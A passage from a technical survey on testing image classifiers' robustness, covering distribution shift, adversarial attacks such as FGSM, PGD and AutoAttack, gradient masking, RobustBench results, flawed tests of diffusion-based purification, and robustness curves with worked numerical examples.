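| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Animal photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Animal photographs only | New cameras | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating ordinary to shifted accuracy, but not off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fell on the same line as neural networks. Where this relationship holds, the most accurate model on ordinary test data is usually also the most accurate on the shifted data.

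A simple mathematical model shows how this can happen. Imagine two classes whose examples form round clouds of points, and a classifier that separates them with a flat boundary through the midpoint between the clouds. Its accuracy depends only on the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's width. Now suppose that in the new data the centres are α times as far apart, the clouds are γ times as wide, and the centres have also moved in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so that last change hardly matters. This leaves

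Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations. If α/γ is 0.7, a clean accuracy of 84.1% (one standard deviation) becomes 75.8%, and 97.7% (two) becomes 91.9%. Every such classifier falls on the same line, however its developers trained it, unless the training data contained information about the shift.

Real images are far more complicated, but Miller and colleagues could still test the theory's prediction that the linear relationship should break down when noise has a different structure from the data. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, while ordinary Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently. With that noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise was correlated across pixels in the same way as CIFAR-10 images.

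When tested on new images collected to replicate CIFAR-10, networks trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy than CIFAR-10 models did, but they still lost some. This suggests that models trained on CIFAR-10 partly learn quirks of the original dataset, and that the new images are somewhat harder for current methods.

### Where the line fails or hides failures

The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and shifted images clearly fails in the tumour test. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on tissue from the new one. A hospital that chose among them by clean accuracy alone would take a large risk. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to break the relation.

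A strong overall relation can also hide groups of images on which models with higher clean accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then used their program, OODSelect, to search for groups of images on which accuracy was negatively correlated with clean accuracy. The table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

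| Shifted test | All images | Largest group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Animals at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of everyday objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 within the group of 55,000. Both can hold if, for example, a weaker model gets 60 of 77 images right in the large group and 10 of the other 23, while a better model gets 58 and 18. The better model gets more images right overall, 76 to 70, but does worse on the large group, which makes up more than three quarters of the images.

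A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so the researchers checked the groups they found on models they had not used in the search. Randomly chosen groups kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a weak one, so the groups they found are not just collections of hard images. At the camera location, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the images left out were more often clear daylight shots. The X-ray group is harder to describe, since 68% of its patients had a certain type of lung-lining condition, compared with 61% of all patients. The negative correlation is for the group's average, so the best models did not necessarily do worse on every patient in it.

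The likely cause is a spurious correlation, a shortcut that works in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognize cows by the grass around them. The model would also do well on photographs of cows on grass in another country, but photographs of cows on sand would expose the shortcut. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, and conclude that these, like the photographs of cows on grass, are the wrong tests for detecting shortcuts. Such benchmarks can still give a good estimate of accuracy in places where the shortcut works.

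Engineers often have no labels for new data, so they may try to estimate a model's accuracy from its outputs. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for this fail when subgroups involve strong spurious correlations. A model's confidence is also a poor indicator of falling accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested models on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four datasets, but average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four.

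### Web data and style datasets

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were good tests of unfamiliar styles for models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but models trained on web images have probably already seen many paintings and sketches. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Prasanna Mayilvahanan's group showing that style datasets overlap with the LAION-400M web collection. The group's work on this problem includes *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025).

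This overlap makes effective robustness hard to interpret. Models trained on extra data reached as much as +29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but only around one or two points on ImageNetV2. Artworks in the extra data could explain this difference, although Taori and colleagues did not test this explanation. As with ImageNet-C, a web-trained model's high score may partly reflect training on similar images.

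Robustness is related to model size and data selection as well as the amount of training data. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured each model's failure rate, the share of correctly classified images that became misclassified, averaged over six kinds of change that included ImageNet-R's styles. The failure rate was about 3 points lower with ten times as much data and about 13 points lower with a model ten times as large, though larger models also tended to have more data. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection of images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

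Researchers can test how much a model's score on sketches depends on having seen similar images in training. They train the model once on a full collection of web images and again on the same collection without sketches and similar artworks, then compare the two scores. Removing only exact copies of the test images is not enough, because a model can learn what a sketched dog looks like from other sketches of dogs.

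## Adversarial attacks as tests of the worst case

Testers can use the same corrupted images or new photographs for every model, but they have to rerun an adversarial attack for each model and image because the most harmful change differs between models.

### The attacker's problem and a one-step solution

Most attacks work with the model's loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the true label. Classifiers generally use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true label. If p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if p is 0.1, it is 2.30. For an input x with true label y, the attacker's problem is to

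maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where x + δ must still be a valid image. An attacker who wants a specific wrong label minimises the loss for that label instead.

The loss is more useful for this search than the predicted label because it usually changes smoothly, while the label stays the same until it flips. The loss's gradient, ∇ₓL, shows how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. Training software already calculates similar gradients for a model's weights, so an attacker with full access to the model can get this one with little computation.

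The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The fast gradient sign method changes every input value by the full budget, increasing it where the gradient of the loss is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change GoogLeNet's label for a photograph.

For example, a classifier with two inputs might compute s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ and answer "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For a cat with inputs (0.5, 0.6), s is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the answer is right. If the model's probability for "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the gradient of the loss is (−1.28, +0.85), and its signs are (−1, +1). One FGSM step with a budget of 0.1 therefore moves the input to (0.4, 0.7), where s is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2 and the classifier answers "dog". A random change of up to 0.1 in each input would cause this mistake only one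 time in twelve.

For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM always finds the worst change under the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 0.05, it would lower s only to 0.05, which proves that no change within that budget can alter the label. The same reasoning fails for a neural network because its gradient differs from point to point. The direction that raises the loss fastest at x may raise it much less a short distance away.

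### Many small steps: PGD and Auto-PGD

The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an iterated form of FGSM that does this, with steps of 0.15ε in most of its experiments. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry's group proposed in 2017, is nearly the same but usually starts from a random point within the budget:

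x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_t), y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the input back to the nearest allowed point if a step takes it outside the budget. In the two-input example, suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.6) with steps of 0.04. It moves to (0.46, 0.64), where s is 0.10, and then to (0.42, 0.68), where s is −0.10 and the label has changed. A third step would reach (0.38, 0.72), which is outside the budget, so the projection moves it to (0.4, 0.7).

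Madry's group found that PGD reached similarly high losses from many random starting points, and took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Testers still repeat the attack from several starting points and count the model as failing on an image if any run succeeds.

PGD's weak point is its fixed step size. Ten steps of 0.05ε can cover at most half of the budget, while very large steps can jump back and forth over the best point. Croce and Hein (2020) removed this choice in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their attack, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset points, which for a run of 100 steps are steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if either of these is true:

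- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found has not improved since.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. Early steps therefore search widely, and later ones refine the best result. Auto-PGD also uses momentum, so each move carries over part of the previous one.

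### Square Attack: searching without gradients

Square Attack is a random search that needs only the model's output scores, so it also works in a black-box setting. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it begins by adding vertical stripes that shift each colour value up or down by ε. It then picks a square at random, tries a new shift of +ε or −ε for each colour channel inside it, and keeps the change if the scores move closer to a mistake. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

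Square Attack is usually weaker than a good gradient-based attack because the attacker learns from each query only whether one guess helped, while a gradient gives a direction for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Square Attack is still valuable for testing because it works even when the gradients are useless.

### Gradient masking

A failed attack may simply have searched badly, so accuracy under attack is only an upper estimate of robust accuracy.

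A failed attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose the two-input classifier first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. Tiny changes to the input now have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. The attack fails, but the harmful change still exists, since the classifier still labels (0.4, 0.7) "dog".

This is called gradient masking, and it can also come from randomness inside the model or from outputs so confident that the computer rounds their gradient to zero. Developers may cause it unintentionally. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They defeated six completely and one partially.

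Several results suggest masking:

- Square Attack breaks more images than PGD, although PGD has more information.
- One step of FGSM breaks more images than many steps of PGD.
- Adversarial images made for a different model work better than an attack on the model itself.
- Accuracy remains high even when the budget is large enough to turn the whole picture grey.
- The loss is jagged, rising and falling sharply between nearby inputs.

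Testers can also calculate whether an attack has finished its search. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) estimates how much further the loss could rise if the current gradient held everywhere within the budget:

FOSC(x_t) = max over allowed δ of ⟨ x + δ − x_t , ∇ₓL(x_t) ⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the original two-input example, FOSC is 0.21 at the start and zero at (0.4, 0.7), where the attack can make no further progress. A high value after many steps means the attack has not settled, often because the loss is jagged. But a low value does not rule out masking. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so FOSC is zero even at the start, although the attack has found nothing.

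### Attacks adapted to a defence

A tester who suspects masking can design an attack around the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack. There are three common techniques:

- **Replacing a step:** The attacker runs the real model forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. In the rounding example, treating the rounded values as if they were the original ones restores the gradient, and FGSM finds (0.4, 0.7) again. This is known as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
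- **Averaging over randomness:** If the model behaves randomly, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. This is known as expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Attacking a stand-in:** The attacker makes adversarial images for a similar model with usable gradients and tries them on the real one.

Wang (2026) combined these ideas in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* to test a new defence. The defended model compares an image's features with a prototype, or typical example, of each class. The prototypes depend partly on the labels an ordinary classifier gives the current batch of images. A tiny change to an image can flip one of those labels and change the prototypes abruptly, which disrupts PGD. Wang therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins: the ordinary classifier alone, and a version of the defended model that used label probabilities instead of fixed labels. Wang then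 tested the real model on the resulting images and used Square Attack as a further check.

An earlier design used only the prototypes from the current batch. Wang found that its apparent robustness was just masking, because images that fooled the ordinary classifier fooled the whole model too. The final version also uses stable prototypes built up during training.

### AutoAttack and the 2020 re-evaluation

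Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and developers have little incentive to do it well for their own models. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks that need no tuning into a standard test called AutoAttack:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.**
- **Auto-PGD with the DLR loss**, which does not depend on how confident the model is.
- **FAB**, a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
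- **Square Attack**, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". Logits are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If z_y is the score of the true label, the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, where 5 belongs to the true label, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. It becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest score. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the predicted labels stay the same, but the probability of the second-ranked label falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then becomes zero, while the DLR loss is still −0.5.

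An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of the four attacks. The combined score can be lower than any individual score, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate more than 50 defended models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. The original figures were too high because developers had tested their models with poorly tuned attacks, or because the defences had masked the models' gradients.

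### What RobustBench adds

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as its standard test. Its ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so an attack can change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Four defences published in 2019 and 2020 score below 1.4% under attack.

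Most of the high-ranking models use adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. Madry's group's 2018 model has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best current results are:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Model | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson's group) | Swin-L (Xu's group) |
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 |
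| Clean accuracy | 93.68% | 78.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 73.71% | 58.3% |
| Source | RobustBench | Wang's test of the top RobustBench model |

Wang lists both models as first on their leaderboards in June 2026. The ImageNet figures come from Wang's own 5,000-image test, so they may differ slightly from the official ones. The CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, was trained on 300 million extra computer-generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Even so, it misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under AutoAttack, and it gets most of those right without an attack.

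Leaderboards omit some strong models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

RobustBench also shows a "best known" robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack score, and researchers can submit stronger attacks. These attacks have made little difference for ordinary adversarially trained models. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, additional attacks lowered the scores of eleven such models, by at most 0.13 points. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench records that a newer attack lowered the top model's score by 0.01 points, to 42.66%.

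Adapted attacks matter much more when developers have added an unusual component to a model. The table compares three such models with the models they were built from. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal signals. The neural ODE block is a set of layers meant to pull slightly different inputs towards the same output.

| Addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, adapted attack |
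|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack alone, all three additions seemed to help, by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the adapted attacks, all three models scored below the originals. The attack on the neural ODE model was quite simple, since it included adversarial images made for the original model. An AutoAttack score is therefore good evidence of robustness for a standard network with adversarial training, but much weaker evidence for a design that changes how gradients flow.

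One small network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and is certified as robust on 32.24% of the images, so better attacks could lower its score by at most 0.4 points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and the leading models have no such certificates.

### How the test protocol changes the score

Running AutoAttack on a large model is expensive, because the attack needs many passes through the network for every image. Wang, who had one graphics processor, reduced the cost in three ways: testing only 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, running Auto-PGD for 40 steps instead of 100, and leaving out FAB. Wang estimates that this raised the scores by about 0.5 points overall. For the four CIFAR-10 models in the study, the comparison with the leaderboard is:

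| Leaderboard rank | Full protocol | Wang's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 70.69% | 71.3% |
| 9 | 67.73% | 67.7% |
| 43 | 57.61% | 58.0% |

Wang attributes the difference to borderline images that the models still classify correctly after 40 attack steps but would misclassify after 100. This is plausible, since a weaker attack can only raise the score. But the score on a random quarter of the test set can easily be a point higher or lower than the score on the whole set, and all four models were tested on the same quarter, so the sample could also explain the difference.

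A difference of half a point hardly matters when every model in a comparison goes through the same test, but it does when someone compares a score from a shortened test with one from the leaderboard, where neighbouring models are often less than half a point apart. For example, Wang's new defence raised the top model's score from 74.1% to 76.4%, a gain of 2.3 points. Comparing 76.4% with the leaderboard's 73.71% would overstate the gain as 2.7 points. The results for MeanSparse and the neural ODE block are a reason to wait for other researchers to attack the new defence before accepting the gain.

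### Masking in TRADES

Gradient masking can also appear in a well-established training method. TRADES, which dates from 2019, is a common form of adversarial training that minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ).

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second term measures how far an attack can move the model's output probabilities from those for the clean image, and β sets the weight of this term.

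Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained models on CIFAR-100 with the same settings and different random seeds, which determine details such as the initial weights. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
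| Masked run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy and PGD would choose the second model, which is about half as robust as the first under AutoAttack. Square Attack exposed most of the difference. In the masked run, AutoAttack's score of 10.4% is lower than the score under any one of its component attacks, which shows why it combines several.

To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten models with each combination of settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The batch size is the number of images the model processes before each weight adjustment.

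| Masked runs out of 10 | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| β = 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| β = 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also cut the number of masked runs from ten to zero.

This probably happens because the model learns to defeat the particular attack used in its training instead of becoming robust. During some periods of training, the masked model was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which wouldn't happen if the attack were working. FOSC rose sharply at the same time. Some models later recovered without help, and Li and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold. Running Square Attack on a few hundred images before choosing a model would be a simple additional safeguard.

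### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD produces a series of altered images, and testers usually look only at whether the last one is misclassified. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the whole path to see whether it contains more information about robustness. The study, from August 2026, used a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing. Durgule trained one model on clean images and two on adversarial images with different budgets, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and three random starts:

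| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves during an attack with a budget of 0.1, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at that budget were also similar, at 73% and 75%, so one would expect similar curves. At a budget of 0.2, one model scored 8% and the other 68%. Durgule concludes from this gap that a loss curve does not reliably indicate robustness, but the curves are for the smaller budget. The results do show that a test at one budget can fail to reveal a collapse at a larger one.

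At the start of the attack, successive gradients pointed in much the same direction for the model trained at 0.1, with an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical. For the model trained at 0.2, the average similarity was only 0.20, although this model was more robust at both budgets. Stable gradients are therefore not necessary for high robust accuracy under PGD.

Another explanation is that the second model partly masks its gradients, since Li and colleagues treat unstable gradient directions as a sign of masking. Durgule used only PGD, so this remains possible. Square Attack would be an obvious check.

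The number of steps before the first mistake separated the three models most clearly. The clean-trained model usually made a mistake after one step, while the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20 steps. This measure is closely related to robust accuracy, which may be why it works best.

### Flawed tests of diffusion-based purification

A purification defence tries to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before classifying it. The most prominent kind uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in many small steps. The defence adds some noise to the input, which should drown out an adversarial perturbation, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

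*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts that DiffPure, an influential diffusion-based defence from 2022, originally had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. This was close to the best adversarially trained models. But the defence is hard to test because an attacker has to calculate gradients through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and because the random noise makes each run different.

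Researchers soon questioned the result. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with gradients averaged over the randomness succeeded more often than AutoAttack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each adversarial image only once understates the risk if an attacker can submit it repeatedly. If an image gets through on 10% of attempts, the defence will usually pass a single test, but an attacker with ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

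*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in the gradient calculations of earlier tests. Rounding in a widely used software library could make the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Some tests averaged over too few random runs, and others ignored part of the path from the input to the output. Kassis and colleagues corrected these problems and averaged over up to 128 runs. They also tested each image several times and counted the attack as successful if the model failed even once. Robust accuracy then fell below 17.19%.

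Part of that fall comes from using a stricter test, since a defence will score lower if it must succeed on every attempt than if it must succeed on only one. But Kassis and colleagues also found that AutoAttack with corrected gradients did much better than earlier attacks when they tested each image only once, so the original scores were too high even for a single attempt.

One defence is to purify the image several times and take a majority vote. This gave some protection against norm-bounded attacks, but not against a new attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion defences had a robust accuracy of 0.0% under the new attack. These results are not comparable with leaderboard scores because the attack limits how different the image looks instead of using an ordinary norm.

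An attacker may not need to know which purifier a system uses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, made adversarial images for one diffusion purifier and tried them on systems with other purifiers, including simple filters and JPEG compression. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. All the systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, which probably made the transfer easier.

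The computation required remains an obstacle to thorough tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weakened diffusion defence that used nine denoising steps and reduced its accuracy to 14.1%. The attack processed about 16 images a day on each Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre processor. At that rate, one processor would need 625 days for the full CIFAR-10 test set.

Newer defences that use randomness face the same difficulty. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built from units that behave like linked oscillators and start in random states. The classifier scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for random models that here averaged gradients over 20 runs. This is higher than any score on the standard leaderboard, but Habibi and colleagues say the scores are not directly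 comparable. To look for masking, they also ran Square Attack, PGD with up to 100 steps and attacks transferred from another model. Gradients are easier to calculate through a few oscillator updates than through a long diffusion process, so the errors that affected DiffPure are less likely here. Still, DiffPure scored 71.29% under AutoAttack-rand, so a high score on that test does not establish that a random defence is robust.

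## Measuring robustness across attack strengths

Every score on the RobustBench leaderboard comes from one perturbation budget, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and a model that leads at that budget may fall behind at another. Suppose a tester knows the smallest harmful change for each of four images, in steps of 1/255. For model A the distances are 3, 3, 9 and 9, and for model B they are 5, 5, 5 and 5. An image survives any budget smaller than its distance, so the robust accuracies are:

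| Budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 50% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| 10/255 | 0% | 0% |

Model B is better at a budget of 4/255 and model A at 8/255, so a developer could make either one look better by choosing the budget.

### Robustness–perturbation curves

A robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Model A's curve starts at 100%, drops to 50% at a budget of 3, stays level until 9 and then drops to zero. Model B's curve stays at 100% until 5 and then drops to zero, crossing model A's. With thousands of images, the steps merge into a slope. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed curves of this kind to replace scores at a single budget.

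Real models cross too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. Their error rates correspond to these robust accuracies:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
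| Maximum margin with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Maximum margin for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Of the four protective methods, adversarial training ranked first at a budget of 1/255 but last at 8/255. Both budgets are within the range that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers that Risse and colleagues checked from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

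They also proved that testing a few more budgets cannot show in general which of two classifiers is more robust. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, one classifier can be better at every budget in the first set and another at every budget in the second. But a curve never rises as the budget grows, so the scores at two budgets bound the scores between them. For example, the network with adversarial training must score between 32% and 62% at 2/255.

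A curve can also show that training has protected a model only up to its training budget. Two of the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, had curves that bent at about their training budget of 0.1. Training may have pushed the harmful changes just past that limit. The clothing classifiers that Durgule attacked fit this explanation, because their robustness carried over to a smaller budget but not to a larger one.

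### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD looks for a mistake within a fixed budget, so a tester has to run it again for every point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where x + δ must still be a valid image. Some of these attacks adjust the budget as they go, shrinking it after each success and expanding it after a failure. One run gives a distance for each image, and the tester can then draw the whole curve by counting how many distances exceed each budget.

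The distances are upper bounds. If an attack finds a harmful change of size 4, the smallest one cannot be larger than 4, but the attack may have missed one of size 3. In the two-input cat-and-dog example, a change just over 0.06 flips the label, so an attack that stopped at the FGSM change of 0.1 would overstate the distance by about two thirds. A curve built from these distances therefore lies on or above the true one.

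Finding the exact distance is hard. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a harmful change exists within a budget is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known method is fast in every case. For small networks, though, a solver can often find the exact distance, and they used one to measure how far off the attacks' estimates were.

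One study ran six attacks and random noise on about 2,300 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and kept the smallest change that made the network misclassify each image. On average, these changes were 2.2% larger than the smallest possible change for CIFAR-10 and 4.1% larger for MNIST. For 98% of the CIFAR-10 images, the difference was smaller than 1/255. Faster settings that took eight hours on a desktop computer did about as well. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) had earlier found that one attack came within 12% of the smallest possible change on a small MNIST network.

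These results are encouraging, but the networks in the 2023 study had at most about 80,000 weights, and none was more than 56% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi also left out 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images because the solver did not find the exact answer. The attacks may have done worse on those images.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

For large networks, testers can only compare attacks with one another. New attacks often look better than old ones because their developers gave them more computation or tested them on different models. To compare attacks fairly, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

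AttackBench allows each attack at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which calculates the model's output, or a backward pass, which calculates a gradient. AttackBench stops the attack at this limit and keeps the best perturbation found, even if the attack later moved away from it. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as Auto-PGD, it searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

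AttackBench then takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. These distances give the lowest curve that the whole pool of attacks can produce. A single attack's score depends on how close the area under its curve comes to the area under this one. Cinà and colleagues called the score "optimality", and later work calls it the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

AOI = (C · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (C · ε₀ − area for the best distances)

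Here C is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the lowest curve reaches zero. The area up to ε₀ is the average distance across all the images. For model A, the distances are 3, 3, 9 and 9, so the area is 6. If an attack finds distances of 4, 4, 9 and 9 instead, the area is 6.5. Since C is 1 and ε₀ is 9, the attack's AOI is (9 − 6.5)/(9 − 6), or 83%.

The index is sensitive to the image that is hardest to attack. If the last distance were 30 instead of 9, the same two errors would give an AOI of 97%. Scores close to 100% can therefore hide noticeable errors on the images that are easiest to attack.

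The table lists the leading attacks by average AOI. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | Auto-PGD (90.9%) | Auto-PGD |
| ℓ2 | DDN (92.9%) | Auto-PGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD (97.6%) | Auto-PGD (97.5%) | Targeted Auto-PGD |

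Targeted Auto-PGD aims at several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one sometimes missed a smaller change that another attack found.

The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its original code but only about 26% in ART, a widely used library. The ART version made five random starts instead of one and used up its queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original code scored only 36.2%, compared with 95.9% for a version in another library that used the DLR loss instead of cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), advises engineers to audit an attack's code before using it to judge a model.

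### Dividing queries among several attacks

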